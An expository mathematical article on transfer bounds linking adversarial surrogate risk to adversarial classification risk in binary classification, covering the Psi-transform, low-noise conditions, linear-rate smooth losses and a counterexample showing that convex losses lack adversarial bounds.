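# Bounds that convert adversarial surrogate risk into adversarial classification risk, and how they guide the choice of training loss

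## Adversarial error, surrogate risk and the gap between them

A binary classifier assigns one of two labels to an input, such as a medical scan or a photograph. Researchers have known since 2013 that a change too small for a person to notice can make a neural network assign the wrong label. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021), in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, give the example of a small advertising sticker that causes a network to misclassify a traffic sign.

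Adversarial training is one of the most popular defences. For each training example, it searches for the small change that does the most damage, then adjusts the model to do better on the changed example. The goal is to reduce the share of inputs that an attacker can push into the wrong class, but training lowers the average of a surrogate loss, a smooth penalty that stands in for the error count. A low average surrogate loss does not by itself imply that few inputs are open to attack.

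A transfer bound is an inequality that limits how far a classifier's error under attack can exceed the lowest possible error, given how far its average penalty exceeds the lowest possible average penalty. Frank (2025) calls such inequalities surrogate risk bounds in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification*, and other papers use the term excess error bounds. Transfer bounds are unrelated to transfer attacks, in which an attacker uses a perturbation built for one model against another.

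### Scores, attacks and risks

The labels are −1 and +1. A model gives each input $x$ a real-valued score $f(x)$ and predicts +1 if $f(x) > 0$ and −1 if $f(x) \le 0$. $\mathbb{P}_1(A)$ is the probability that a random example lies in the region $A$ and has label +1, and $\mathbb{P}_0(A)$ is the same for label −1. The measures $\mathbb{P}_0$ and $\mathbb{P}_1$ have a combined total mass of 1.

The attacker knows the classifier and the true label, and may move $x$ to any point $x'$ at distance at most $\varepsilon$, the perturbation budget. An input with label +1 is lost if some reachable point has a score of 0 or less, and an input with label −1 is lost if some reachable point has a positive score. The adversarial classification risk is the probability of losing an input:

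$$R^\varepsilon(f)=\int \sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf 1_{f(x')\le 0}\,d\mathbb{P}_1(x)+\int \sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\mathbf 1_{f(x')>0}\,d\mathbb{P}_0(x).$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the supremum is the largest value the attacker can achieve. The supremum is taken inside the average because the attacker responds to each input separately.

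Nobody minimises this quantity directly. The derivative of an indicator is zero wherever it exists, as Frank points out, so gradient descent receives no signal about which way to adjust the model. Other algorithms fare little better, since minimising the adversarial error count is NP-hard for most model classes, according to Awasthi and colleagues. Training therefore replaces the indicator with a surrogate loss $\phi$, a continuous, non-increasing function of the margin. The margin is the label times the score, $t=yf(x)$, which is positive when the prediction is right and large when it is right by a wide distance. The adversarial surrogate risk is

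$$R_\phi^\varepsilon(f)=\int \sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\phi(f(x'))\,d\mathbb{P}_1(x)+\int \sup_{\|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon}\phi(-f(x'))\,d\mathbb{P}_0(x).$$

Since $\phi$ never increases, the worst loss within reach is simply $\phi$ at the smallest margin within reach.

Let $R^\varepsilon_*$ and $R^\varepsilon_{\phi,*}$ be the smallest values of the two risks over all measurable functions, which in practice means any function one could write down. The excess classification risk of $f$ is $R^\varepsilon(f)-R^\varepsilon_*$ and its excess surrogate risk is $R^\varepsilon_\phi(f)-R^\varepsilon_{\phi,*}$, both of which are nonnegative.

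### The losses

Six losses recur in the literature on these bounds. The value at margin 0 appears in the table because it enters nearly every bound.

| Loss | $\phi(t)$ | $\phi(0)$ | Convex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | $\max(0,1-t)$ | 1 | yes |
| Squared hinge | $\max(0,1-t)^2$ | 1 | yes |
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^{-t})$ | $\log 2\approx 0.69$ | yes |
| Exponential | $e^{-t}$ | 1 | yes |
| ρ-margin, $\rho>0$ | $\min(1,\max(0,1-t/\rho))$ | 1 | no |
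| Shifted sigmoid, $\tau>0$ | $1/(1+e^{t-\tau})$ | $1/(1+e^{-\tau})$ | no |

Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, trace the hinge loss to the support vector machine, the exponential loss to the boosting algorithm AdaBoost and the logistic loss to logistic regression. These losses are convex, which makes training a convex problem if the score is linear in the model's parameters, so every local minimum is a global one. This remains true under attack, because the adversarial loss is a supremum of convex functions and is therefore convex. For a deep network the problem is not convex whichever loss one picks, so a convex loss has less of an advantage.

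The two non-convex losses level off for badly misclassified inputs. The ρ-margin loss equals 1 for every negative margin and falls linearly to 0 at margin $\rho$. The shifted sigmoid is a smooth step whose midpoint is at $\tau$ instead of 0. It belongs to a family of losses that Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues designed for the adversarial problem in *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022).

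### Conditional risk

Much of the theory reduces to what happens at a single point. Suppose that an input at $x$ has label +1 with probability $\eta$ and that the model gives it the score $\alpha$. The expected surrogate loss there is the conditional risk, and its smallest value over all scores is the minimal conditional risk:

$$C_\phi(\eta,\alpha)=\eta\,\phi(\alpha)+(1-\eta)\,\phi(-\alpha),\qquad C^*_\phi(\eta)=\inf_\alpha C_\phi(\eta,\alpha).$$

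For the hinge loss, a short calculation gives $C^*_\phi(\eta)=2\min(\eta,1-\eta)$, attained at a score of +1 or −1. For the exponential loss, Bartlett and colleagues derive the best score $\tfrac12\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$ and the minimum conditional risk $2\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}$. At $\eta=0.3$, the best score is about −0.42, which has the correct sign, and the conditional risk is about 0.92. At $\eta=1$, the loss keeps falling as the score grows, so no finite score is best. This is why the definition uses an infimum instead of a minimum.

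Without an attacker, the surrogate risk is the average of $C_\phi(\eta(x),f(x))$ over the data, and one can minimise it separately at each point. The minimum risk is then the average of $C^*_\phi(\eta(x))$, and $C^*_\phi$ alone determines the transfer bound, through the Ψ-transform. Under attack, the loss at $x$ depends on the scores in a neighbourhood of $x$, and the best score at one point depends on which nearby inputs the attacker can move there.

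### Two touching intervals

A one-dimensional example illustrates the two excesses. Let points labeled −1 be uniform on $[-1,0]$ and points labeled +1 be uniform on $[0,1]$, with mass 1/2 each, and let $\varepsilon=0.1$. Without an attacker, a threshold at 0 makes no errors. The figures that follow are calculated from the definitions above.

Let $f(x)=x$. The attacker can push an input with label +1 to a score of 0 or less exactly when the input lies in $[0,0.1]$, which has mass 0.05. By symmetry, inputs with label −1 contribute another 0.05, so $R^\varepsilon(f)=0.1$.

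No classifier has a lower risk. We can pair each input labeled −1 at a point $x$ in $[-0.2,0]$ with the input labeled +1 at $x+0.2$. The attacker can move both to $x+0.1$, and whichever label the classifier gives that point, it misclassifies one of the two inputs. The pairs cover an interval of length 0.2 with density 1/2, so every classifier has an adversarial risk of at least 0.1. (A duality theorem extends this argument to arbitrary data.) The same pairing gives a bound for the hinge loss. If $f$ has score $s$ at $x+0.1$, the two losses there add up to at least $(1-s)+(1+s)=2$, so the adversarial hinge risk is at least 0.2. The function $f(x)=10x$ attains this bound. Hence $R^\varepsilon_*=0.1$ and $R^\varepsilon_{\phi,*}=0.2$.

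The hinge risk of $f(x)=x$ is much higher. An input with label +1 at $x$ has the smallest reachable margin $x-0.1$ and so the loss $1.1-x$. Both sides contribute equally:

$$R^\varepsilon_\phi(f)=2\cdot\tfrac12\int_0^1(1.1-x)\,dx=0.6.$$

Moving the threshold to 0.3 gives $f(x)=x-0.3$. Under attack, this function misclassifies every input with label +1 up to 0.4 and no input with label −1, so its adversarial error is 0.2. Its adversarial hinge risk is 0.61, the sum of $\tfrac12\int_0^1(1.4-x)\,dx=0.45$ from the positive side and $\tfrac12\int_{-0.8}^0(0.8+x)\,dx=0.16$ from the negative side. The table also includes a steeper version of this function.

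| $f(x)$ | Classification risk | Excess | Hinge risk | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10x$ | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| $x$ | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| $x-0.3$ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.41 |
| $5(x-0.3)$ | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The functions $x$ and $10x$ label every input identically, with or without an attack, so the hinge excess of 0.4 comes entirely from scores too close to 0. Moving the threshold to 0.3 doubles the adversarial error but adds only 0.01 to the hinge risk. Ranking models by surrogate risk can even put them in the wrong order: $5(x-0.3)$ has a lower hinge risk than $x$ but twice the adversarial error. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (2025) states more generally that a smaller surrogate risk need not mean a smaller classification error, even for a consistent loss.

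### What a transfer bound guarantees

A transfer bound has the form

$$R^\varepsilon(f)-R^\varepsilon_*\;\le\;\Gamma\big(R^\varepsilon_\phi(f)-R^\varepsilon_{\phi,*}\big)\quad\text{for every } f,$$

where $\Gamma$ is a non-decreasing function that is continuous at 0, with $\Gamma(0)=0$. If training brings the excess surrogate risk down to $\delta$, the adversarial error is within $\Gamma(\delta)$ of the best achievable. The inequality runs in one direction only: $f(x)=x$ has a large hinge excess and no excess error at all. Because it must hold for every function, the least favourable one sets its size. In the example, $5(x-0.3)$ forces any valid $\Gamma$ for the hinge loss to satisfy $\Gamma(0.25)\ge 0.1$. Whether the hinge loss has a valid $\Gamma$ under attack is a separate question, which these four functions cannot settle.

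Every loss in the list is at least $\phi(0)$ when the margin is 0 or negative, so the surrogate risk itself bounds the adversarial error: $R^\varepsilon(f)\le R^\varepsilon_\phi(f)/\phi(0)$ for all data. But for $f(x)=10x$ this shows only that the adversarial error is at most 0.2, while the true value is 0.1, the lowest any classifier can achieve. Because the hinge risk cannot go below 0.2, this inequality can never show that a classifier reaches that minimum. Comparing excess risks avoids this problem by subtracting the minimum possible value from each risk.

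A transfer bound does not determine the minimum adversarial classification risk. In the example of the touching intervals, an attacker can still cause errors on one input in ten when the excess risk is zero, and on three in ten at $\varepsilon=0.3$. The excess surrogate risk also cannot be calculated from a training log alone, because it depends on the minimum surrogate risk, which is usually unknown on real data. For example, a measured hinge risk of 0.6 is an excess of 0.4 if the minimum is 0.2.

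A transfer bound over all measurable functions covers only the error from using a surrogate. Bartlett and colleagues separate this error from two others, which come from having a finite sample and from using a limited class of models. Zhong (2025), in *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory*, writes the excess risk as the sum of an estimation error, which is the gap in risk between the learned function and the best function in the class, and an approximation error, which is the gap between the best function in the class and the best function overall. If a network is too small to come near the optimal surrogate risk, the approximation error keeps the right-hand side of the bound large however long the training runs.

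### Consistency, rates and two meanings of calibration

Most theoretical work on surrogates has studied a weaker property, consistency. A loss is consistent for a data distribution if, for every sequence of functions, the classification risk tends to its minimum whenever the surrogate risk does. The loss is simply called consistent if this holds for all distributions, and adversarially consistent if it holds for all distributions when both risks are replaced by their adversarial versions.

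Consistency is a statement about limits and, as Zhong stresses, offers no guarantee for the approximate minimiser that a finite sample produces. Linear and square-root bounds both imply consistency, but they can give very different guarantees for such a minimiser. If the excess surrogate risk is 0.0001 and both bounds have constant 1, the linear bound limits the excess error to 0.0001, while the square-root bound allows up to 0.01, a hundred times more.

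The two notions are closely related, though. Meunier and colleagues restate consistency for a given distribution: for every tolerance $\xi>0$ there is a $\delta>0$ such that an excess surrogate risk of at most $\delta$ guarantees an excess classification risk of at most $\xi$. So some function $\Gamma$ exists whenever a loss is consistent for that distribution. The hard part of proving a transfer bound is finding $\Gamma$ explicitly and, where possible, finding one that works for all distributions.

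These definitions depend on how a zero score is treated. Awasthi and colleagues count it as an error for either label. Meunier and colleagues object with an example in which all the data are at a single point and both labels are equally likely. A score of 0 minimises the surrogate risk of every convex loss there, but under that convention its error is 1, while the lowest possible error is 1/2. Convex losses would then fail even without an attacker, which contradicts the classical theory. Treating a zero score as a prediction of −1 removes the problem.

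Papers use the word "calibration" in two senses. For Bartlett and colleagues, a loss is classification-calibrated if, at every $\eta$ other than 1/2, restricting the score to the wrong sign strictly raises the minimal conditional risk. Without an attacker, this is equivalent to consistency, and Frank and Niles-Weed (2023), in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*, note that many authors use the two words interchangeably. In the adversarial papers, calibration is a different, weaker property, which amounts to consistency for data concentrated at one point $x$, with the attacker free to move within the ball around it. The definition does not involve other inputs whose balls overlap with this one.

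A loss can therefore be adversarially calibrated without being consistent. In a 2020 conference paper, Bao, Scott and Sugiyama inferred that certain losses were consistent from their calibration for linear classifiers. Awasthi and colleagues showed a year later that this inference fails.

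## The conversion when there is no attacker

With a perturbation budget of zero, the two risks become the ordinary error rate $R(f)$ and the ordinary average loss $R_\phi(f)$, with minima $R_*$ and $R_{\phi,*}$. The standard transfer bound is

$$\Psi\big(R(f)-R_*\big)\;\le\;R_\phi(f)-R_{\phi,*},\qquad \Psi(\theta)=\phi(0)-C^*_\phi\!\left(\tfrac{1+\theta}{2}\right).$$

*Surrogate Regret Bounds for Polyhedral Losses* (Frongillo and Waggoner, 2021) traces bounds of this kind to Tong Zhang, who used them in 2004 to prove consistency. Bartlett and colleagues generalised his results two years later with the Ψ-transform. The bound holds for every loss with $C^*_\phi(1/2)=\phi(0)$. Every convex loss meets this condition, because when both labels are equally likely, the expected loss at a score $s$ is the average of $\phi(s)$ and $\phi(-s)$, and by convexity this average is at least $\phi(0)$.

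### From one input to the whole distribution

Suppose an input has label +1 with probability $\eta>1/2$, and let $s$ be its score. Predicting +1 is wrong with probability $1-\eta$, and predicting −1 is wrong with probability $\eta$. A positive score therefore has no excess error, and a negative score has an excess error of $\theta=\eta-(1-\eta)=2\eta-1$, which is 0 when the two labels are equally likely and 1 when the label is certain.

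How much surrogate risk does the wrong sign cost? If $s\le 0$, then $\phi(s)\ge\phi(-s)$, because the loss never increases. The conditional risk puts the larger weight, $\eta$, on the larger of these two values, so

$$\eta\,\phi(s)+(1-\eta)\,\phi(-s)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\phi(s)+\tfrac12\phi(-s)\;\ge\;\phi(0).$$

The best score at this input has risk $C^*_\phi(\eta)$, so a score with the wrong sign has excess surrogate risk of at least $\phi(0)-C^*_\phi(\eta)$, which equals $\Psi(\theta)$. The same argument applies when $\eta<1/2$, with $\theta=1-2\eta$. When the sign is right, the excess error is zero, and $\Psi(0)=0$. So at every input, $\Psi$ of the excess error is at most the excess surrogate risk.

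The last step averages over inputs. $C^*_\phi$ is concave because it is an infimum of functions that are linear in $\eta$, and this makes Ψ convex. By Jensen's inequality, a convex function of an average is at most the average of the function's values. So Ψ of the average excess error is at most the average excess surrogate risk, which is the bound.

Inverting $\Psi$ gives a bound on the error itself. Frank proves that a loss is consistent exactly when $C^*_\phi(\eta)<\phi(0)$ at every $\eta\ne 1/2$. For a loss covered by the theorem, this means $\Psi(\theta)>0$ for every $\theta>0$. Since $\Psi$ is convex and $\Psi(0)=0$, it is then strictly increasing, so its inverse exists and serves as the function $\Gamma$ in the transfer bound.

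No smaller $\Gamma$ is valid for all distributions. Suppose every input has the same $\eta>1/2$ and $f$ is 0 everywhere. Then $f$ always predicts −1, its excess error is $\theta$, and its excess surrogate risk is $\phi(0)-C^*_\phi(\eta)=\Psi(\theta)$, so the bound holds with equality.

### What the convex losses give

Finding Ψ for a given loss takes one minimisation. For the squared hinge, setting the derivative of $\eta(1-s)^2+(1-\eta)(1+s)^2$ to zero gives $s=2\eta-1$, and substituting gives $C^*_\phi(\eta)=4\eta(1-\eta)$. For the logistic loss, the best score is $\ln\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$, and the minimal conditional risk is the binary entropy $H(\eta)=-\eta\ln\eta-(1-\eta)\ln(1-\eta)$. The last two columns show the largest excess error the bound allows at two levels of excess surrogate risk.

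| Loss | $C^*_\phi(\eta)$ | $\Psi(\theta)$ | At 0.02 | At 0.0002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | $2\min(\eta,1-\eta)$ | $\lvert\theta\rvert$ | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| Squared hinge | $4\eta(1-\eta)$ | $\theta^2$ | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| Exponential | $2\sqrt{\eta(1-\eta)}$ | $1-\sqrt{1-\theta^2}$ | 0.20 | 0.020 |
| Logistic | $H(\eta)$ | $\ln 2-H\big(\tfrac{1+\theta}{2}\big)$ | 0.20 | 0.020 |

The hinge bound is linear, and the other three behave like square roots at these levels. For small $\theta$, the exponential and logistic transforms are both close to $\theta^2/2$, so their columns agree.

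The numbers in a column are not enough to rank the losses, because multiplying a loss by 2 doubles its excess risk without changing the classifier, and an excess of 0.02 may be much harder to reach with one loss than with another. The exponent, which is 1 for the hinge loss and 1/2 for the others, does not change when a loss is rescaled.

Inputs whose two labels are almost equally likely cause the slow rate. At $\eta=0.55$, a score of 0 gives the wrong prediction and an excess error of 0.1. The excess surrogate risk is 0.1 for the hinge loss, 0.01 for the squared hinge loss, and about 0.005 for the exponential and logistic losses. A model can therefore misclassify many such inputs while its logistic risk is almost optimal.

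### Three cases with a linear bound

A second inequality covers any consistent loss, convex or not. For a wrong-signed score at an input with $\eta>1/2$, the conditional risk splits into two parts:

$$C_\phi(\eta,s)=\theta\,\phi(s)+(1-\theta)\,\frac{\phi(s)+\phi(-s)}{2}\;\ge\;\theta\,\phi(0)+(1-\theta)\,C^*_\phi(\tfrac12).$$

Since $C^*_\phi$ is symmetric and concave, it is largest at 1/2. Replacing $C^*_\phi(1/2)$ by the smaller $C^*_\phi(\eta)$ and subtracting $C^*_\phi(\eta)$ from both sides shows that the excess surrogate risk is at least $\theta\,(\phi(0)-C^*_\phi(\eta))$. If $\phi(0)-C^*_\phi(\eta)$ stays above a positive constant at every input, the excess error is at most the excess surrogate risk divided by that constant. Frank gives three ways for this to happen in a single proposition and extends all three to the adversarial risks.

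The first is a property of the loss. If $C^*_\phi(1/2)<\phi(0)$, the bracket is positive even for a coin-toss label, and

$$R(f)-R_*\;\le\;\frac{R_\phi(f)-R_{\phi,*}}{\phi(0)-C^*_\phi(1/2)}$$

for all data. No convex loss qualifies. For the ρ-margin loss, $\phi(0)=1$ and $C^*_\phi(1/2)=1/2$, so the constant is 2 whatever the value of $\rho$. That is not the best constant, since a direct calculation for this loss gives 1. For the shifted sigmoid, $C^*_\phi(1/2)$ is also 1/2, and the constant is $2(1+e^{-\tau})/(1-e^{-\tau})$. It is about 4.3 at $\tau=1$ and grows without limit as $\tau$ approaches 0, where the loss becomes the ordinary sigmoid.

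The other two cases are conditions on the data. If some classifier makes no errors, so that $R_*=0$, then $\eta$ is 0 or 1 at almost every input. In this case $C^*_\phi$ is zero for any loss that tends to 0 at large margins, and the constant is $1/\phi(0)$, which is 1 for the hinge, squared hinge and exponential losses and about 1.44 for the logistic loss. If the excess logistic risk is 0.02, the excess error is then at most 0.029 instead of 0.2.

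Massart's noise condition allows errors but excludes ambiguous inputs by requiring $|\eta-1/2|\ge\alpha$ almost everywhere, for some $\alpha>0$. The constant becomes $1/(\phi(0)-C^*_\phi(1/2-\alpha))$. For a convex loss this equals $1/\Psi(2\alpha)$, which can be large. With $\alpha=0.1$, the more likely label can have a probability as low as 60%, and the constant is 25 for the squared hinge loss and about 50 for the exponential and logistic losses. An excess exponential risk of 0.02 would then guarantee only that the excess error is at most 0.99.

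Convexity gives a better constant. Because Ψ is convex and starts at 0, the ratio $\Psi(\theta)/\theta$ never decreases as $\theta$ grows, so $\Psi(\theta)\ge\theta\,\Psi(2\alpha)/(2\alpha)$ at every input that satisfies the condition. The constant is then $2\alpha/\Psi(2\alpha)$, which at $\alpha=0.1$ is 5 for the squared hinge and about 10 for the exponential and logistic losses. With noise, the linear bound improves on the unconditional bound only once training is close to the optimum. For the exponential loss, both bounds are about 0.2 at an excess surrogate risk of 0.02, but at 0.0002 the linear bound is 0.002, a tenth of the unconditional one.

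### When ambiguous inputs are rare

Massart's condition fails if even a small share of inputs has $\eta$ close to 1/2, which happens whenever $\eta$ varies continuously from below 1/2 to above it. A weaker low-noise condition, associated with Alexandre Tsybakov, allows these inputs if they are rare. It requires constants $B$ and $q$ such that the probability of drawing an input with $|2\eta(x)-1|\le t$ is at most $Bt^q$ for every $t>0$.

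Let $\delta$ be the excess surrogate risk, and split the misjudged inputs at a threshold $t$. Those with $\theta\le t$ have excess error at most $t$ each and total probability at most $Bt^q$, so together they contribute no more than $Bt^{q+1}$. For the rest, the three curved losses in the table all satisfy $\Psi(\theta)\ge\theta^2/2\ge t\theta/2$, so their total excess error is at most $2\delta/t$. Choosing $t=\delta^{1/(q+2)}$ balances the two parts:

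$$R(f)-R_*\;\le\;(B+2)\,\delta^{\frac{q+1}{q+2}}.$$

The exponent is 1/2 when $q=0$, which imposes no condition, 2/3 when $q=1$, and close to 1 when $q$ is large. For example, if $\eta(x)$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, then $q=B=1$ and the bound is $3\delta^{2/3}$. At $\delta=10^{-6}$ this bound is 0.0003, compared with 0.0014 from the unconditional bound for the exponential loss. At $\delta=0.02$ it is 0.22, slightly worse than the 0.20 in the table.

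### Piecewise-linear losses and curved losses

For guarantees that hold for all data, the form of the bound depends on the shape of the loss. Frongillo and Waggoner studied prediction problems with finitely many labels and finitely many possible predictions, such as classification and ranking. They call a loss polyhedral if it is the maximum of finitely many linear functions. The hinge loss, for example, is the maximum of 0 and $1-t$. They prove that every consistent polyhedral loss has a linear transfer bound.

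In the binary case, the reason is the shape of Ψ. If the loss is piecewise linear, then so is $C^*_\phi$, and therefore so is Ψ. Since $\Psi(0)=0$ and Ψ is positive for $\theta>0$, its first piece has some slope $c>0$. Because Ψ is convex, it follows that $\Psi(\theta)\ge c\theta$.

The general proof works differently. For fixed label probabilities, every consistent loss has a linear bound, but for many losses the constant grows without limit as the probabilities approach a tie. For the exponential loss it is roughly $2/\theta$. A polyhedral loss avoids this because the possible label probabilities divide into finitely many flat-sided regions, each with one score that is optimal throughout. Both excess risks are linear within a region, so only its corners need checking. For the hinge loss the regions are $0\le\eta\le1/2$, where −1 is an optimal score, and $1/2\le\eta\le1$, where +1 is. At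 the corner $\eta=1/2$, neither prediction has any excess error. At $\eta=0$ and $\eta=1$, a wrong prediction has an excess error of 1 and an excess hinge risk of at least 1, so the constant is 1.

Their second theorem gives a lower bound on $\Gamma$. It assumes that the gradient of the loss is locally Lipschitz, meaning that it cannot change arbitrarily fast, and that the expected loss is strongly convex near a score on the decision boundary. Under these assumptions, any valid $\Gamma(\delta)$ is at least a constant times $\sqrt\delta$ for small $\delta$. The proof holds the score at the boundary and moves the label probabilities towards a tie. If $\theta$ is their distance from the tie, the excess error shrinks in proportion to $\theta$ and the excess surrogate risk in proportion to $\theta^2$.

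For a margin loss with a second derivative at 0, one can read off the constant. At score 0 the conditional risk has slope $\theta\phi'(0)$ and curvature $\phi''(0)$, so moving to the best score lowers it by about

$$\Psi(\theta)\approx\frac{\phi'(0)^2}{2\,\phi''(0)}\,\theta^2 .$$

The coefficient is 1 for the squared hinge and 1/2 for the exponential and logistic losses, which matches the table. Only the behaviour of the loss near margin 0 matters. Frongillo and Waggoner give the example of a Huber loss, which equals the squared hinge down to margin −1 and is a straight line below that, where inputs are badly misclassified. This loss is not strongly convex overall, but its rate is still a square root.

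The theorem requires a positive second derivative at 0, so the local strict convexity in Frank's summary is too weak a condition. A convex loss that equals $1-t+t^4$ near 0 is strictly convex there, but its second derivative at 0 is zero. Minimising the conditional risk gives a Ψ proportional to $\theta^{4/3}$, and so a bound of order $\delta^{3/4}$, which is better than a square root. The square-root rate that Zhong calls universal for smooth margin losses also depends on positive curvature at 0.

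### Smooth convex losses with linear bounds

Until recently, many researchers took these results to mean that a convex loss could be smooth or have a linear bound, but not both. Mahdavi and colleagues had observed the same trade-off in 2014 for a family of smoothed hinge losses, where more smoothing made the surrogate risk easier to estimate from data but weakened the transfer bound. Cao, Bao and colleagues (*Establishing Linear Surrogate Regret Bounds for Convex Smooth Losses via Convolutional Fenchel–Young Losses*, 2025) and Mohri and Zhong (*Linear-Core Surrogates*, 2026) have since constructed convex losses that have both properties.

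Mohri and Zhong keep the loss straight around the decision boundary and attach smooth tails. With logistic tails, their loss is

$$\phi(t)=\begin{cases}2+2\ln(1+e^{-1-t}) & t<-1\\[2pt] 1-t+2\ln 2 & -1\le t\le 1\\[2pt] 2\ln(1+e^{1-t}) & t>1.\end{cases}$$

The slopes match at both joins, so the gradient is continuous. To prove the linear bound, consider an input with $\eta\ge1/2$. Giving it the score 1 has conditional risk $\phi(0)-\theta$. The minimum conditional risk is no larger, so $\Psi(\theta)\ge\theta$, and the bound has constant 1, as for the hinge loss. This does not contradict Frongillo and Waggoner, because the curvature is zero throughout the straight section. Curvature explains the slow rate of ordinary smooth losses, as Mohri and Zhong say when they compare their result with the universal rate. They also informally attribute the slow rate to a gradient that vanishes at the origin,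 but this cannot explain it for the logistic loss, whose slope there is −1/2.

Where the loss is smoothed also matters. Mohri and Zhong warn that Huber-style smoothing, which inserts a quadratic piece near the boundary, generally brings back the square root in the bound. But the hinge loss has its corner at margin 1, so rounding it only between 0.5 and 1.5 leaves the loss linear around margin 0. The same argument, with the score 0.5 in place of 1, then gives a linear bound with constant 2.

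Cao and colleagues start from the minimal conditional risk and derive a loss from it. In the binary case they add the smallest possible error probability, $\min(\eta,1-\eta)$, to the entropy $H(\eta)$. The sum has a corner at $\eta=1/2$, which makes Ψ linear near 0, while the strong concavity of the entropy makes the resulting loss smooth. This loss is exactly half of the formula above. Mohri and Zhong describe it as an instance of their family of losses.

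The construction of Cao and colleagues also covers any problem with a finite number $N$ of possible predictions. Each vector of scores determines a set of weights on the predictions that sum to 1, and the excess surrogate risk is at least the weighted average of the predictions' excess errors. Choosing the prediction with the largest weight, which is at least $1/N$, gives a linear bound with constant $N$. Drawing a prediction at random, using the weights as probabilities, lowers the constant to 1, with the bound then applying to the expected error. With two labels and a score $s$ between −1 and 1, the weight on +1 is $(1+s)/2$. A score of 0 leads to a coin toss, whose expected excess error is $\theta/2$ instead of $\theta$.

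Mohri and Zhong object that this framework replaces the usual rule of predicting the label with the highest score. But Cao and colleagues prove that, for ordinary multiclass classification with the entropy above, choosing the largest weight is the same as choosing the highest score. They also show that their losses, unlike the hinge loss, allow the label probabilities to be recovered from the optimal scores. The losses cannot be strongly convex, because Frongillo and Waggoner proved that a smooth, strongly convex loss cannot have a linear bound.

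A straight section of any width is enough in principle for a linear rate. If it runs from $-\tau$ to $\tau$, Mohri and Zhong obtain the constant $1/\tau$. They computed both excess risks exactly for a biased coin with $\eta$ between 0.5001 and 0.6. For widths $\tau$ from 0.1 to 5, the excess error was proportional to the excess surrogate risk. At $\tau=10^{-5}$ the curve coincided with the square-root curve of the logistic loss, and they conclude that the linear rate disappears. It still holds, but only at excess errors too small for the experiment to reach. For logistic tails, one can calculate that Ψ is close to $\tau\theta+\theta^2$ when $\theta$ is small, so the linear term dominates only when $\theta$ is below $\tau$. The smallest $\theta$ in their experiment was 0.0002, twenty times $\tau$.

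## Why the standard argument breaks under attack, and which losses survive

The proof of the standard bound calculates how much a wrong sign increases the loss at a single input, then averages over inputs. With an attacker, inputs can no longer be treated separately, because the loss at $x$ depends on the scores of its neighbours. This breaks the proof in two places, and a better proof can repair only one of them.

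### Both signs within reach

Suppose that an input at $x$ has label +1 with probability $\eta$. Let $m$ be the smallest score within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ and $M$ the largest. If the label is +1, the attacker moves the input to the point with score $m$. If the label is −1, the attacker moves it to the point with score $M$. The expected surrogate loss at $x$ is therefore

$$\eta\,\phi(m)+(1-\eta)\,\phi(-M).$$

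Without an attacker, $m$ and $M$ are equal, and the classifier is wrong with probability $\eta$ or $1-\eta$. With an attacker, there may also be both positive and negative scores in the ball around $x$. The attacker then succeeds whatever the label is, so the probability of error is 1. The smallest possible probability of error is $\min(\eta,1-\eta)$, so the excess error is $\max(\eta,1-\eta)$, which is at least 1/2. When $\eta=1/2$, every prediction has zero excess error in the standard setting, but under attack a ball with mixed signs has an excess error of 1/2.

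The surrogate loss may barely penalize a mixture of signs. In the mixed case $m\le 0<M$, so $\phi(m)$ and $\phi(-M)$ are both at least $\phi(0)$, and both approach $\phi(0)$ as $m$ and $M$ approach 0. The lowest expected loss at $x$ is $C^*_\phi(\eta)$, the same as without an attacker. Meunier and colleagues prove that it can't be lower because the attacker can always leave $x$ where it is, and that it is no higher because the attacker gains nothing by moving $x$ when the score is constant on the whole ball. A mixture of signs therefore has an excess surrogate risk of at least $\phi(0)-C^*_\phi(\eta)$, and the excess can be arbitrarily close to this bound. The bound is zero for a convex loss when both labels are equally likely ($\eta=1/2$).

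The standard argument also fails at the averaging step. Without an attacker, the minimum risk is the average over inputs of the lowest expected loss at each input. In the example of the touching intervals, inputs labelled −1 fill $[-1,0]$, inputs labelled +1 fill $[0,1]$, and $\varepsilon=0.1$. Every label is certain, so each input taken alone could have a hinge loss of 0. The minimum adversarial hinge risk is still 0.2, because the attacker can move inputs from both classes to the same points, where they need opposite scores. Rewriting the adversarial risk as an ordinary risk under the worst attack repairs this step. No rewriting of the risk fixes the problem of mixed signs, because the loss itself causes it.

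### Two classes on the same ball

Meunier and colleagues turned the mixed signs into a counterexample by placing all the data at a single point with a coin-toss label. Frank and Niles-Weed adapted it to data spread over a region. Let both classes be uniform on the same ball of radius $R$, with mass 1/2 each, and let $\varepsilon=2R$, so that the attacker can move any input to any other point of the ball. No classifier can have an error below 1/2, because the labels are coin tosses everywhere. A constant score of 0 reaches 1/2. Now consider

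$$f_n(x)=\begin{cases}\;\;\,1/n & \text{at the centre}\\ -1/n & \text{everywhere else.}\end{cases}$$

The attacker moves each input labelled −1 to the centre and each input labelled +1 to any other point. Every input then has margin $-1/n$, so the adversarial classification risk is 1 and the adversarial surrogate risk is $\phi(-1/n)$. For the hinge loss, the surrogate risk is $1+1/n$ and its minimum is $C^*_\phi(1/2)=1$. At $n=100$, the excess hinge risk is 0.01 and the excess classification risk is 0.5. As $n$ grows, the excess hinge risk tends to 0 while the excess classification risk stays at 0.5.

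A transfer bound for the hinge loss would need $\Gamma(1/n)\ge 1/2$ for every $n$, which is impossible if $\Gamma$ is continuous at 0 with $\Gamma(0)=0$. The same argument applies to any convex loss, since $\phi(-1/n)$ tends to $\phi(0)$ and $\phi(0)$ is the minimum risk. So no convex loss has a transfer bound that holds for all distributions, however slow the rate. This rules out such bounds even for the smooth convex losses of Cao and colleagues and of Mohri and Zhong, which have linear bounds in the standard setting.

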